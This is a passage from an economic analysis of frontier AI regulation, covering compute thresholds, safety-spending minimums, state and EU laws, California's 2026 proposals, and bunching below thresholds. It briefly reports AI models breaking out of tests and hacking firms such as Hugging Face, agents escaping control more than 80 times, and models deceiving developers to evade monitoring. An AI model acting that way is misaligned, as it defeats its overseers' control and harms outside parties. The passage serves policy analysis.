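A regulator who is unsure where to set the minimum should probably lean towards strictness. If the minimum were $124 million, the right level for the 10^27 model, a developer would spend $46 million more than needed on safety for a 10^26 model, at a net cost to society of about $28 million. Spending $46 million too little would cost society $134 million. In this example, the minimum would have to reach $232 million before the rule left society worse off than no rule for a 10^26 model. These figures assume that the developer trains the same model either way, but a stricter minimum gives it more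 reason to stay below the compute threshold.

One kind of flat rule, a limit on remaining expected harm, would fit models of every size, because at the efficient stopping point that harm is always 1/*k*, which is $20 million here. The law could therefore require developers to bring remaining expected harm down to $20 million and let them decide how much to spend. Compliance would be hard to check, however. For the 10^26 model, the developer would have to show that the chance of a $100 billion disaster is no more than 1 in 5,000, and no test can measure that. In practice, regulators rely instead on things they can observe, such as which tests the developer ran.

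### Sliding scales, tiers and liability

On a sliding scale, required spending would rise with compute. For *a* = 1, the formula in millions of dollars is

$$78 + 46 \times \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{C}{10^{26}}\right)$$

A developer that used 10% more compute would have to spend about $2 million more on safety work. If the scale began at 2 × 10^24 FLOP, where the efficient level is zero, the cost would not jump at any point. But the law would then cover many more models, and its formula would depend on two numbers that nobody knows well.

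Tiers are cruder but easier to write down, because the rule needs only three or four numbers. Suppose each tier spans a tenfold range of compute and sets the minimum spending that suits the middle of the range. The minimum between 10^26 and 10^27 is then $101 million. Developers spend $23 million too much on models at the bottom of that tier and $23 million too little on those at the top. These errors cost society at most about $20 million per model, compared with $134 million under no rule. The drawback is a new jump in cost at the start of every tier.

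Liability needs no formula, because a developer that expects to pay for harm will spend more on a more dangerous model. But it leaves a gap of ln(1/*φ*)/*k* at every model size. It also fails for the largest models if their disasters are bigger rather than more likely, because the developer can't lose more than its assets. It is probably sensible to combine liability for harms that developers can afford to pay for with a spending minimum for those they can't.

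### When a minimum lowers safety

The discussion so far has assumed that one developer does all of the safety work. In practice, a provider trains a general model and other firms adapt it, so each side can leave the safety work to the other. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak minimum safety standard can then make the final product less safe.

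In the simplest version of their model, the provider brings the technology to safety level *x*, and a specialist firm then raises it to *y*. Customers pay more for safer products, so revenue equals *y*, and the provider receives a share *δ* of it. Costs grow with the square of the work each side does:

$$\text{provider's payoff} = \delta y - x^2$$

$$\text{specialist's payoff} = (1-\delta)\,y - (y-x)^2$$

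The specialist moves last and adds (1 − *δ*)/2 to whatever level of safety it receives. The provider knows this and chooses *x* = *δ*/2. Final safety is therefore 0.5 however they split the revenue. The next table uses the same formulas, with the revenue split equally.

| Minimum | Provider's level | Final safety | Provider's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
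| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Provider must reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Provider 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With no rule, the provider does some safety work because the specialist would not make up for the missing work. If the rule sets a minimum of 0.49 on the specialist, the specialist must reach that level however little the provider has done, so the provider can do nothing and still collect its share. Safety falls slightly, and the specialist loses nearly all of its profit. At an equal split, any minimum on the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, and the lowest of these minimums cut safety by about a quarter.

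In Laufer and colleagues' worked example, the two firms can also renegotiate the split once they know the rule. They settle on 88% for the provider, which then does half of the safety work, while the specialist earns nothing. Safety still ends at 0.49 instead of 0.50. Laufer and colleagues also prove that, with costs of this form, for every split that gives both sides something, some minimum just below the unregulated level lowers safety. A minimum at or above that level can't lower it.

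The last row of the table shows the opposite result. When the law sets suitable minimums for both firms, safety doubles and each firm earns more than it did with no rule. Both firms would have liked to agree to this beforehand, but without a law to bind them, the specialist, which moves last, would have gained by cutting back on safety.

Compute thresholds put duties on the provider, so the backfiring result is mainly a warning about the alternative of regulating only the uses of AI. In this model, when a minimum safety requirement makes the provider add safety, final safety rises by the same amount, because the specialist's contribution does not change.

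Tsoy reaches a different answer on both kinds of rule. In that model, a minimum on downstream firms has no effect until it exceeds what they already do, and above that point it always raises safety. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues using simple cost curves and leaving out competition and detailed bargaining. The order of events probably matters most. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests before it negotiates its fee, so it can charge more if its safety work saves the downstream firms money. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the two sides fix their shares first, so the provider gets nothing for saving the downstream firm some work.

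Rules on providers are less effective in Tsoy's model because downstream firms respond by doing less. Suppose each firm wants the equivalent of 100 units of safety data from its own field, and the provider's more general data counts for the square root of its amount. If the provider collects 2,500 units, they count for 50, and each firm adds 50 of its own. If a rule makes the provider collect 6,400 units, they count for 80, and each firm adds only 20. The total stays at 100 until the provider must collect more than 10,000 units. Up to that level, the rule can still save the industry money, because all the firms share the provider's work, but it doesn't improve safety.

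Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks. Downstream firms already do very little about these risks, so they have little to cut, and a rule on the provider should take effect almost at once. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement and finds that a strict enough rule can drive the provider out of the market.

Subsidies avoid that last problem, but the public pays for them. In the running example, a government that paid half the cost of safety work would raise spending by $14 million, and it would have to pay 90% to close the gap.

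### What the laws require

On this analysis, a threshold law should be judged by whether it makes developers do more than they already did. SB 53 includes the California Legislature's finding that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published safety frameworks. For those companies, the duty to have a framework requires little more than they were already doing.

Under the two state laws, the duties below apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and in the EU they apply to models above 10^25 FLOP.

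| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work | Publish a framework and comply with it | Publish a framework and comply with it | Test the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, keep it secure |
| Internal use | Send the state a summary of risk assessments, normally every three months | Send the state a summary of risk assessments, normally every three months | No separate duty |
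| Release | Publish a transparency report | Publish a transparency report | Have technical documentation ready |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report without undue delay |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Not required by the Act, but the Commission can test models itself |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

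Only the EU law requires developers to reduce the risk. The state laws require a developer to describe how it handles the risk and then do what it described. This makes a voluntary promise binding, but the developer writes the promise, and its lawyers have good reason to keep it modest.

The state penalties are also small. A developer that has promised more safety work than it would otherwise choose can break the promise and pay the penalty. The table below shows the most spending that one penalty could enforce in the running example if the developer were certain to be caught.

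| Penalty | Where it comes from | Most it could enforce |
|---|---|---|
| None | | $32 million |
| $1 million | SB 53; RAISE Act, first violation | $39 million |
| $3 million | RAISE Act, later violations | $44 million |
| $10 million | Earlier versions of both | $56 million |
| $30 million | Earlier RAISE Act, later violations | $80 million |

An analysis for the California State Assembly records the cut in SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes New York's cuts from $10 million and $30 million. The original $30 million would have been just enough to enforce the efficient level in this example. That is a coincidence of the numbers chosen, but reasonable changes to them would not close the gap between $1 million and $28 million. Penalties for several violations could add up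 to more. The EU maximum is much higher, at $300 million for a developer with $10 billion of revenue.

Smaller developers above 10^26 FLOP must publish a shorter transparency report and report incidents in both states. But the civil penalties in both laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so smaller developers face no fine for breaching these duties.

Unlike New York and California, Illinois requires independent audits, starting in 2028 under SB 315. New York dropped them from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A draft of California's SB 53 that the State Assembly analyzed would have required audits from 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow.

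### When the duties start

A company becomes a frontier developer under SB 53 when it begins training a model that it intends to train with more than 10^26 operations, and from then on it must not punish safety staff who report serious dangers. A model becomes a frontier model only when its training has passed that number, so an accident halfway through training might not count as a reportable incident. The transparency report is due at release, and letting outside testers use a model doesn't count as release. A developer that keeps a model in-house never has to publish a report on it. It must still report any critical safety incident to the state, and a large developer must also send the state confidential summaries of its risk assessments.

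New York uses the same definitions and also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists owners and contact people but contains nothing about safety, so the requirement is a registration rather than an approval. In the EU, the duty to mitigate covers risks that arise during development, but the Act's rules apply to models that developers place on the EU market, so they probably don't cover a model that never leaves the company.

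When a duty begins affects spending because developers can direct safety work at particular stages. Suppose that $200 million of the running example's $1 billion in expected harm would occur before release, and that reducing it takes separate work, such as better isolation of test systems. The developer's share of that harm is $20 million, so its first dollar of this work would save it only a dollar, and it spends nothing. The efficient amount is $46 million. A duty that begins at release would not close any of that $46 million gap.

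The definition of a reportable incident has a similar gap. SB 53 covers deaths, injuries and actual catastrophes, the only categories listed in CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. An AI system that breaks out of a test and hacks another company without hurting anyone can still easily fall outside the definition.

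### California's November 2026 proposals

Several such break-outs became public in the summer of 2026, and Governor Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety law. The resulting report came out on November 16, and its proposals would replace much of SB 53's approach. According to the Governor of California's press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state rather than the companies should set baseline standards, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. The press release also proposes a power to cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. In the running example, the duty would change from one that works mostly through *φ* to one that can set the level directly. How much spending this would add depends on how high the state sets the standards, which the legislature has yet to decide.

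It is also unclear who would have to meet the standards. The press release refers to all AI companies, while UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes standards for major developers. Applying them to all companies would remove the problem of models just below the threshold, but a single level would then have to fit an even wider range of sizes.

Licensed auditors would do the checking and give the state their unredacted findings. The panel has reason to protect their independence. Rif Saurous of the nonprofit auditor METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel suggests that state officials might assign auditors to companies, so that no company picks its own. It also suggests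 a surcharge on audit fees to pay for a public computing cluster, which is an odd choice because it would raise the price of any checking developers do beyond what is required.

California already has part of what mandatory audits would need. Two laws enacted in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, set up independent verifiers and a registry of AI auditors. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives May 2027 as the deadline for the verifiers' criteria and December 2027 for key work on the registry. Mandatory audits could hardly begin much before then.

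Emergency shutdown is the proposal that drew the most attention. Officials could immediately halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The developer could challenge the order in court, but the order would stay in force during the challenge unless a court suspended it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. Large developers would also have to show that they can shut down their models.

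A shutdown power could reduce harm directly, by stopping a disaster early, and could also raise safety spending beforehand. Suppose a developer starts with a 5% chance of a shutdown that would cost it $1 billion, and that safety work lowers this chance as fast as it lowers the chance of disaster. The shutdown risk adds $50 million to the developer's initial expected loss of $100 million and raises its safety spending from $32 million to $40 million. The effect depends on officials seeing the evidence. A developer that controlled what they saw could avoid an order by hiding problems instead of fixing them, so the shutdown power needs the independent auditors to work.

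The report also recommends cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Like the other proposals, this one needs a vote in the legislature to become law.

### The suit against OpenAI

On the day the report came out, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* describes the suit as the first by a state over AI models' cyberattacks. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face was a foreseeable result (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem every major lab had identified (Associated Press,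 *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

The two claims rest on older, more general law that has no compute threshold. The state alleges that OpenAI broke its ban on unfair and fraudulent business practices, partly by making misleading statements about safety, and that the company's testing is a public nuisance. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state supports the nuisance claim by arguing that the damage unsafe testing could do to outsiders outweighs its value to society. This comparison is fairly close to the one that defines the efficient stopping point, and it applies to conduct before release, where the threshold laws require the least.

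The fines would be small. IBTimes UK reports that the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and that OpenAI had told the state it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. A court could count the violations differently, but the other remedies are likely to matter more.

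The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profit it made from the alleged practices. In the running example, the developer gains $28 million by spending $32 million on safety instead of $78 million. Taking back that gain removes the incentive to underspend only if the developer expects to be caught every time. If it has a 50% chance of being caught, it still gains $14 million on average.

The remaining remedy is a court order to change how OpenAI works, which would set a minimum for a single company. A court could fit such an order to that company's models far more closely than a statute could. But its rivals could go on as before, so any safety spending that slowed OpenAI down would also weaken its position in the market. A threshold law at least binds every large developer. As of the filing, no court had ruled on either claim.

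## Predicting how developers respond near the line

A compute threshold law applies only to developers that cross the threshold, and a developer whose planned model is slightly over it can train a smaller one instead. A regulator needs a rough estimate of how many would do this, because a strict requirement that most of its targets avoid may achieve less than a lighter one.

### The notch

A notch is a jump in a developer's total cost when it crosses a compute threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that in the EU, the duties to test a model, reduce its risks and report incidents all begin at 10^25 FLOP. A developer just below that threshold normally has none of these duties.

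Call the line *T* and the cost of being covered *F*. Each developer also has an ideal size, *C*\*, which is the training compute it would choose if there were no law. Suppose that training a smaller model, of size *C*, reduces its profit by

$$b\,\bigl(\log_{10}(C^*/C)\bigr)^2$$

Here *b* is the profit a developer would lose by training a model with a tenth of the ideal compute. The loss is quadratic because profit is nearly flat around its peak, so small cuts cost little. If *b* is $1 billion, using 10% less compute than the ideal costs the developer about $2 million, and using half as much costs about $91 million.

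A developer whose ideal size is above the line can train the model it wants and pay *F*, or it can train one just under the line. (Going any smaller would give up profit for nothing.) It holds back if

$$b\,\bigl(\log_{10}(C^*/T)\bigr)^2 < F$$

Dividing by *b*, taking the square root and undoing the logarithm gives

$$C^* < T \times 10^{\sqrt{F/b}}$$

Every developer with an ideal size between *T* and this limit trains just under the line. This causes bunching (an excess of models just below the line) and leaves a gap above the line where nobody trains. The table shows how far the gap extends when *b* is $1 billion.

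| Cost of being covered, *F* | Illustrative duty | Ideal sizes affected |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Preparing documents | Up to 1.11 × *T* |
| $10 million | Modest outside testing | Up to 1.26 × *T* |
| $28 million | The $78 million spending minimum in the running example | Up to 1.47 × *T* |
| $100 million | One month's delay | Up to 2.07 × *T* |
| $250 million | Two and a half months' delay | Up to 3.16 × *T* |

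Even a light duty leads some developers to use less training compute, since a developer barely above the line gives up almost nothing by dropping below it. But a law that requires only paperwork would affect very few developers. If compliance cost $250 million, a developer that wanted to train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP would cut its compute to a third of that to stay under a line at 10^26.

Bunching depends on how much a duty costs the developer, which can differ a lot from the amount of safety work the duty produces. The $78 million minimum costs the developer only $28 million. A month's wait for an official to read a file costs it $100 million and may not make anything safer. A regulator that wants demanding duties without much bunching should therefore start by removing delays that serve no purpose.

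Like the other values in the example, *b* is uncertain. If *b* were $250 million, the spending minimum would affect ideal sizes up to 2.2 times the line, compared with only 1.13 times if *b* were $10 billion. Developers can also lower *b*. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes techniques that raise a model's abilities while saving training compute, and a developer that has them loses less by staying below the line.

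### What society loses when a developer holds back

It's tempting to think that a smaller model is at least a safer one. In the running example, it isn't.

Complying with the flat minimum of $78 million would cost a developer whose ideal model size is 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP about $23 million (less than $28 million, because the developer of a larger model already spends more on safety). Shrinking the model to just under 10^26 FLOP would cost $13 million, so the developer shrinks it. The expected harm before any safety spending falls from $1.3 billion to $1 billion, but the developer also cuts its safety spending from $37 million to $32 million, and the remaining expected harm is $200 million at either size. Complying would have reduced it to $26 million.

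Compared with having no law, society has lost $13 million of profit and gained nothing. Compared with compliance, it is $146 million worse off.

The rule is still worthwhile when some developers hold back. Suppose ideal sizes are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 10^26 and 10^27. If nobody held back, the minimum would benefit society by an average of about $99 million per model. When developers with ideal sizes up to about 1.4 × 10^26 hold back, the average benefit falls to $78 million. Bunching therefore removes about a fifth of the benefit. Nearly all of that loss is safety work that developers avoid, and a small part is the profit they give up by training smaller models.

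### When an exemption beats covering everyone

A compute threshold exempts small models, and economists have studied similar exemptions for small firms. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, models firms that differ in efficiency, which the regulator can't observe. Each unit of output causes external harm of *h*_N if the firm is unregulated and a smaller harm, *h*_R, if it is regulated. Complying has a fixed cost and a cost per unit. A firm is exempt if its output is at or below a set level, *q*_E.

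The most efficient firms produce more than the exemption threshold, *q*_E, and comply with the rule. The least efficient produce less than *q*_E, as they would with no rule. Firms in between produce exactly *q*_E. Some of them have cut their output sharply to qualify for the exemption. If the rule covered every firm, others would be smaller and some would not be in business.

In Kaplow's model, a firm should be regulated if doing so reduces harm by more than it costs in compliance and lost profit. The fixed cost makes this more likely for large firms, which is the usual argument for exempting small ones. But an exemption can easily include firms that should be regulated. In the running example, applying the $78 million minimum to a model of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would gain society about $130 million, so a line at 10^26 wrongly exempts that model. Exempting a model of 10^24 FLOP is justified, because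 its expected harm is only $10 million before any safety spending.

Kaplow also points out that exempting small firms is ironic, because they often have few assets and so liability deters them least. A poorly funded AI developer just below the line would be in this position.

Economists usually treat shrinking to qualify as pure waste. Kaplow shows that it can be good for society. A firm on the margin is indifferent between complying at its larger output, *q*_R, and shrinking to *q*_E, so its own gains and losses cancel. All that changes is the harm to others, by

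$$h_N\,q_E - h_R\,q_R$$

Suppose a regulated firm makes 150 units that each do $2 of harm, for a total of $300. If it cuts output to 100 units and is no longer regulated, and each unit then does $2.50 of harm, total harm falls to $250 and society gains. If each unregulated unit does $5 of harm instead, total harm rises to $500.

Kaplow proves that a rule with a well-chosen exemption is always better than no rule, and that the best rule may be one that no firm has to comply with. If the exemption threshold is just below the largest firms' preferred output, those firms cut output slightly to stay exempt. They lose almost no profit, and the harm they do falls in proportion to their output.

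That result relies on a fixed amount of harm per unit. The developer in the running example cuts its safety spending when it shrinks its model, which cancels the benefit. If it kept spending $37 million, shrinking the model from 1.3 × 10^26 to 10^26 would reduce the remaining expected harm from $200 million to $154 million, far more than the $13 million of lost profit. Whether bunching reduces harm therefore depends on whether developers cut their safety budgets when they shrink their models. A company that uses the same safety team and tests for every model would fit Kaplow's assumption better.

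Adding a very small exemption to a rule that covers everyone has two effects. A few regulated firms that were barely profitable cut their output to the exempt level, which removes nearly all of their harm. Unregulated firms also enter the market. If their profits exceed the harm they do, the exemption is worth having. If unregulated output is very harmful and regulation would remove most of that harm, it is better to cover everyone.

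Kaplow proves that it can be best to exempt no firms, however expensive compliance is, because a cost that drives a harmful firm out of business also removes its harm. This is a problem for the common argument that a compute threshold is justified because it spares startups the burden of complying. In Kaplow's framework, sparing them that burden justifies an exemption only if the exempt models do little enough harm when unregulated.

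A government could avoid the problem by taxing each firm for the harm it does, at a higher rate for exempt output than for regulated output. Firms would then choose correctly whether to be regulated. If only exempt output is taxed, the tax should be lower than the harm, because regulated firms also do some harm they don't pay for, and a full tax would push too many firms to grow into regulation. For AI, liability would have the same effect as both taxes if developers could pay for the largest disasters, but they can't.

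### Evidence from firms, cars and banks

Many French labor laws apply only to firms with 50 or more employees. These firms must, among other things, set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and report details of every employee to the Labor Ministry. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, following a pattern called a power law. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) measured how far the French data depart from this pattern around 50 employees. They used tax records covering all French firms from 1995 to 2007, about 200,000 of them in manufacturing.

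France has a spike in the number of firms with 49 employees and a shortage of firms with 50 to about 59. The United States has no such spike below 50. Of French firms with exactly 49 employees, 12% had the same number a year later, compared with 4% of those with 47 and 2% of those with 52. Firms just under the line are unusually productive for their size, as one would expect if some of them wanted to be larger.

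Garicano and colleagues estimate that the laws cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labor, partly offset by a fixed saving of nearly one worker's wage. The total cost is therefore only about a fifth of one worker's wage at 50 employees and two fifths at 59. That such a small cost visibly changes the size of firms fits the square root in the bunching formula. (They put the laws' total cost at 3.4% of GDP, but mainly because French wages can't fall enough to prevent higher unemployment, which has little to do with bunching.)

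Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, found that carmakers adjust fuel economy ratings so that a car just qualifies for a lower rate of the US Gas Guzzler Tax or a better fuel economy label. AI developers have similarly precise control over training compute, since they can stop training at almost any point.

The evidence on US banks is the most useful for a regulator because it includes periods before the thresholds and after Congress relaxed the rules. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed extra duties on banks with more than $10 billion of assets, and further duties above $50 billion. At $10 billion, the duties included an annual stress test with published results for banks that had been above the line for four consecutive quarters, according to Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's blog. The MReport, a trade magazine, gives the blog's main figures. Among banks with $9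 billion to $11 billion of assets, 48% of quarterly observations were below $10 billion in the five years before the Act and 77% in the five years after it. There was no such shift among banks with $7 billion to $9 billion.

Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, used about 40,000 quarterly observations of banks from 2001 to 2019. Before the Dodd-Frank Act, there were 1.09 banks just above $10 billion in assets for every one just below, and afterwards there were 0.42. There was no comparable change at $20 billion or $40 billion, where no new duties began. The bunching just below $10 billion shrank after Congress relaxed the rules in 2018.

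Economists have also run the bunching calculation backwards, inferring the cost of the duties from how far banks were willing to shrink to avoid them. The marginal bank at the $10 billion line would otherwise have had about $11 billion of assets, which implies a cost of 0.41% of annual profit. Banks' own estimates are usually much larger. A regulator could estimate AI developers' costs the same way instead of relying on their complaints. If *b* is $1 billion and the gap above a compute threshold ends at 1.26 times the line, the duties cost about $10 million.

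Bunching by banks seems to have done little damage. Alvero and colleagues estimate that the Act reduced the output of firms that depend on bank loans by about 0.02%. In their simulations, the largest banks also gain market share because middle-sized banks limit their growth and fewer small banks enter the market. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026) is more critical, arguing that badly placed cutoffs create "compliance cliffs" that distort firms' behavior. Its paper covers Dodd-Frank's upper threshold, which has since risen from $50 billion to $100 billion and $250 billion.

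Spreading duties over several thresholds makes the added burden at each one smaller. US regulators did this in 2019, replacing a single category of large banks with four. Siedlarek and Wang, in *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks*, found less bunching below $50 billion afterwards. But the change also removed the $50 billion threshold, so the finding doesn't show that smaller steps reduce bunching overall. In the bunching formula, splitting the cost of one threshold equally between two cuts developers' forgone profit by about 29%, but raises the number that hold back at one threshold or the other by about 41%. Developers that stop at the second threshold still have the first set of duties.

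### What carries over to AI

The bank figures provide a rough check on *b*. If a cost of 0.41% of profit is just enough to make a bank shrink from $11 billion to $10 billion, then *b* is about 2.4 times annual profit. For a developer with $500 million of profit at stake, that would be $1.2 billion, close to the figure assumed above. AI profits may not respond to size as bank profits do, but the assumption is at least not unreasonable.

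Growth rates affect the prediction much more. The average bank in the study by Alvero and colleagues grew by 7.7% a year, so it would need about 15 months to grow from $10 billion to $11 billion. If an AI developer's ideal size quadrupled every year, it would pass through the whole range affected by a $28 million duty in a little over three months, and through the range affected by a $250 million duty in ten months. Bunching would therefore delay each developer briefly rather than permanently limit its size. Vincent Hui of the consultancy Cornerstone Advisors told The MReport that, even among banks, many may only be putting off crossing the line while they prepare.

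AI models also grow in steps. If each new model is four times as large as the last, there is about a 28% chance that a developer will want to build one in the range affected by the $28 million duty. Usually, its models would go from below that range to above it. With the $250 million duty, the chance rises to 83%.

The notch probably matters most for a developer's first covered model. The duties apply to a French firm or a US bank as a whole company, and US state laws partly treat AI developers the same way. Once a developer has written a safety framework and set up incident reporting, its next model above the line adds much less work. The studies of firms and banks may be a better guide to the states' $500 million revenue threshold than to the compute threshold, although a fast-growing company would have to turn customers away to keep its revenue below $500 million.

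Averages are of limited use when only a handful of developers are near the line. If five companies could train a model of about 10^26 FLOP, a prediction that 20% will hold back means that one will, and it matters which one. A company in a close race may have a very high *b*, because a slightly weaker model could lose it most of its customers. Having few developers also makes it easier to watch each of them. The European Commission's power to designate models below its line makes staying below it less attractive. If a developer saw a 50% chance of designation, a $28 million duty would affect only developers whose ideal model size is up to 1.31 times the line, instead of 1.47 times.

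### Looking for bunching among AI models

As of December 2026, no study appears to have tested whether AI models bunch just below the compute thresholds. Such a test would compare the number of models just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP with the number just above, and the public data would hardly be enough for it.

The first problem is that there are few models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites estimates of about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, only two of them above 10^26. If the other 28 were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about three would be between 10^25 and 1.26 × 10^25, the range that a $10 million duty affects. Suppose an equally wide band just below the line would normally contain three more. If all three developers above the line kept their models just below it instead, the split would be six below and none above, which chance alone would produce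 once in 64 times. If only one did, the split would be four to two, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven, in the same direction, about one time in three.

Having more models will help, but not enough to rule out chance. The paper's median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26, so about 84 would fall between the two lines and perhaps eight in a band of the same width. If three of eight developers held back, eleven models would fall below the line and five above. Chance would still produce a result like that about one time in ten.

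Secrecy is a worse problem. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) notes that most well-known commercial models are released without a published figure for total training compute, so outsiders have to estimate the number of parameters and tokens. If those estimates can put the total off by a factor of two in either direction, they can't show which side of the threshold a model is on when the affected range spans only a factor of 1.26. In France, small errors in employee counts blurred the spike at 49 employees, even though the data covered hundreds of thousands of firms. A developer that had deliberately stopped just short of a threshold would also have little desire to publicize it.

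The estimates for individual models are no more helpful. *Data-Centric AI Governance* gives 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 5.0 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini 1.5. Neither is close to a threshold, and both models came out before the EU adopted its law.

There is also no good earlier period for comparison, whereas the bank studies had years of data from before the Dodd-Frank Act. Very few models had reached 10^25 FLOP when the EU adopted that threshold in 2024, and almost none had reached 10^26 when President Biden's order introduced it in 2023. Nobody knows how models would have been distributed around either number without the thresholds. A regulator could learn more by asking each developer how large a training run it had planned and why it stopped where it did.

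## Choosing what to measure

One reason to consider measuring something other than training compute is that developers control compute very precisely, so they can keep a model just below a legal threshold. They couldn't do this with a quantity they didn't control. Another reason is that the law uses compute only as a proxy for danger, and a model trained with less compute can be more dangerous than one trained with more.

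### What a measure has to do

A regulator wants a measure that tracks risk, so that the models above the threshold are the ones that need more safety work. The developer should know its value before training ends, because some harm can happen during training. Officials should be able to check it cheaply, and it should be hard to manipulate. US law on children's products comes close to this by limiting lead to 100 parts per million. A laboratory can directly measure lead, the substance that does the damage, but AI has no comparable substance to measure.

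A better measure of risk can put a threshold in a more sensible place, but even with a perfect measure, the required spending would jump at the threshold while risk varies continuously. In the running example, a model of 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP needs only about $0.4 million more safety spending than one of 0.99 × 10^26, but a flat minimum that begins at 10^26 requires $78 million for the larger model and nothing for the smaller one.

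Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler scored eleven possible measures in *Training Compute Thresholds*. The table below gives six of them. The scores are first-pass judgments. Loss is a model's average error when it predicts text, and effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

| Measure | Tracks risk | Easy to measure | Hard to manipulate | Available before training |
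|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| Loss | Medium to high | Medium to high | High | No |
| Tests of ability | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes |

Compute does at least as well as anything else in every column except the first, which is the most important one.

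### Compute as a first filter

Compute is an imperfect measure of risk, and Heim and Koessler don't claim otherwise. Compute correlates with loss (a model's prediction error), loss with ability, and ability with risk, but each correlation is loose. If all three were 0.9 (1 would be a perfect match) and their errors were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.9³, or about 0.73. If all three were 0.7, it would be about 0.34.

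They argue that a crude measure is good enough to set aside the many models that are very unlikely to cause a disaster. Developers then test the rest, and the results determine which safeguards each model needs. The US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risks in a similar way. It first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carries out a full study only if it does.

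Suppose, to use invented numbers, that developers release 1,000 models a year, that 20 of them are as dangerous as the 10^26 model in the running example, and that thorough tests cost $2 million per model. Testing every model would cost $2 billion. Testing only the 50 models picked out by a compute filter would cost $100 million. If those 50 included 18 of the dangerous models, the two misses would cost society $268 million, at $134 million each, far less than the $1.9 billion of extra testing needed to find them. But if the filter missed 15 of the dangerous models, the misses would cost $2.01 billion, and testing everything would be the better policy.

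Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes the same case on behalf of startups, many of which could not afford to test every model for dangerous abilities. Compute thresholds are also easier to enforce, because a cloud company can confirm how much compute a developer used without seeing the model's design or training data.

Because compute is a crude filter, Heim and Koessler want it to trigger mainly reporting, testing and precautions that a developer can drop if they prove unnecessary. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise holds that compute should not decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that compute thresholds may be the only workable option until governments can evaluate models themselves, and that requiring registration does little harm if it catches the wrong model. By these standards, compute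 alone should not trigger a $78 million minimum.

Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is hard to manipulate, since a developer that uses less of it normally gets a less capable model. This is less reassuring than it sounds because the developer in the running example cut its safety spending along with its compute. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* adds that a threshold gives developers another reason to get more capability from less compute. This is true, but the cost of compute already gives them a strong reason. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^26 operations at roughly $70 million, so halving the compute would save about $35 million, more than the $28 million that the spending minimum costs a developer at the threshold.

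### Hooker's objection

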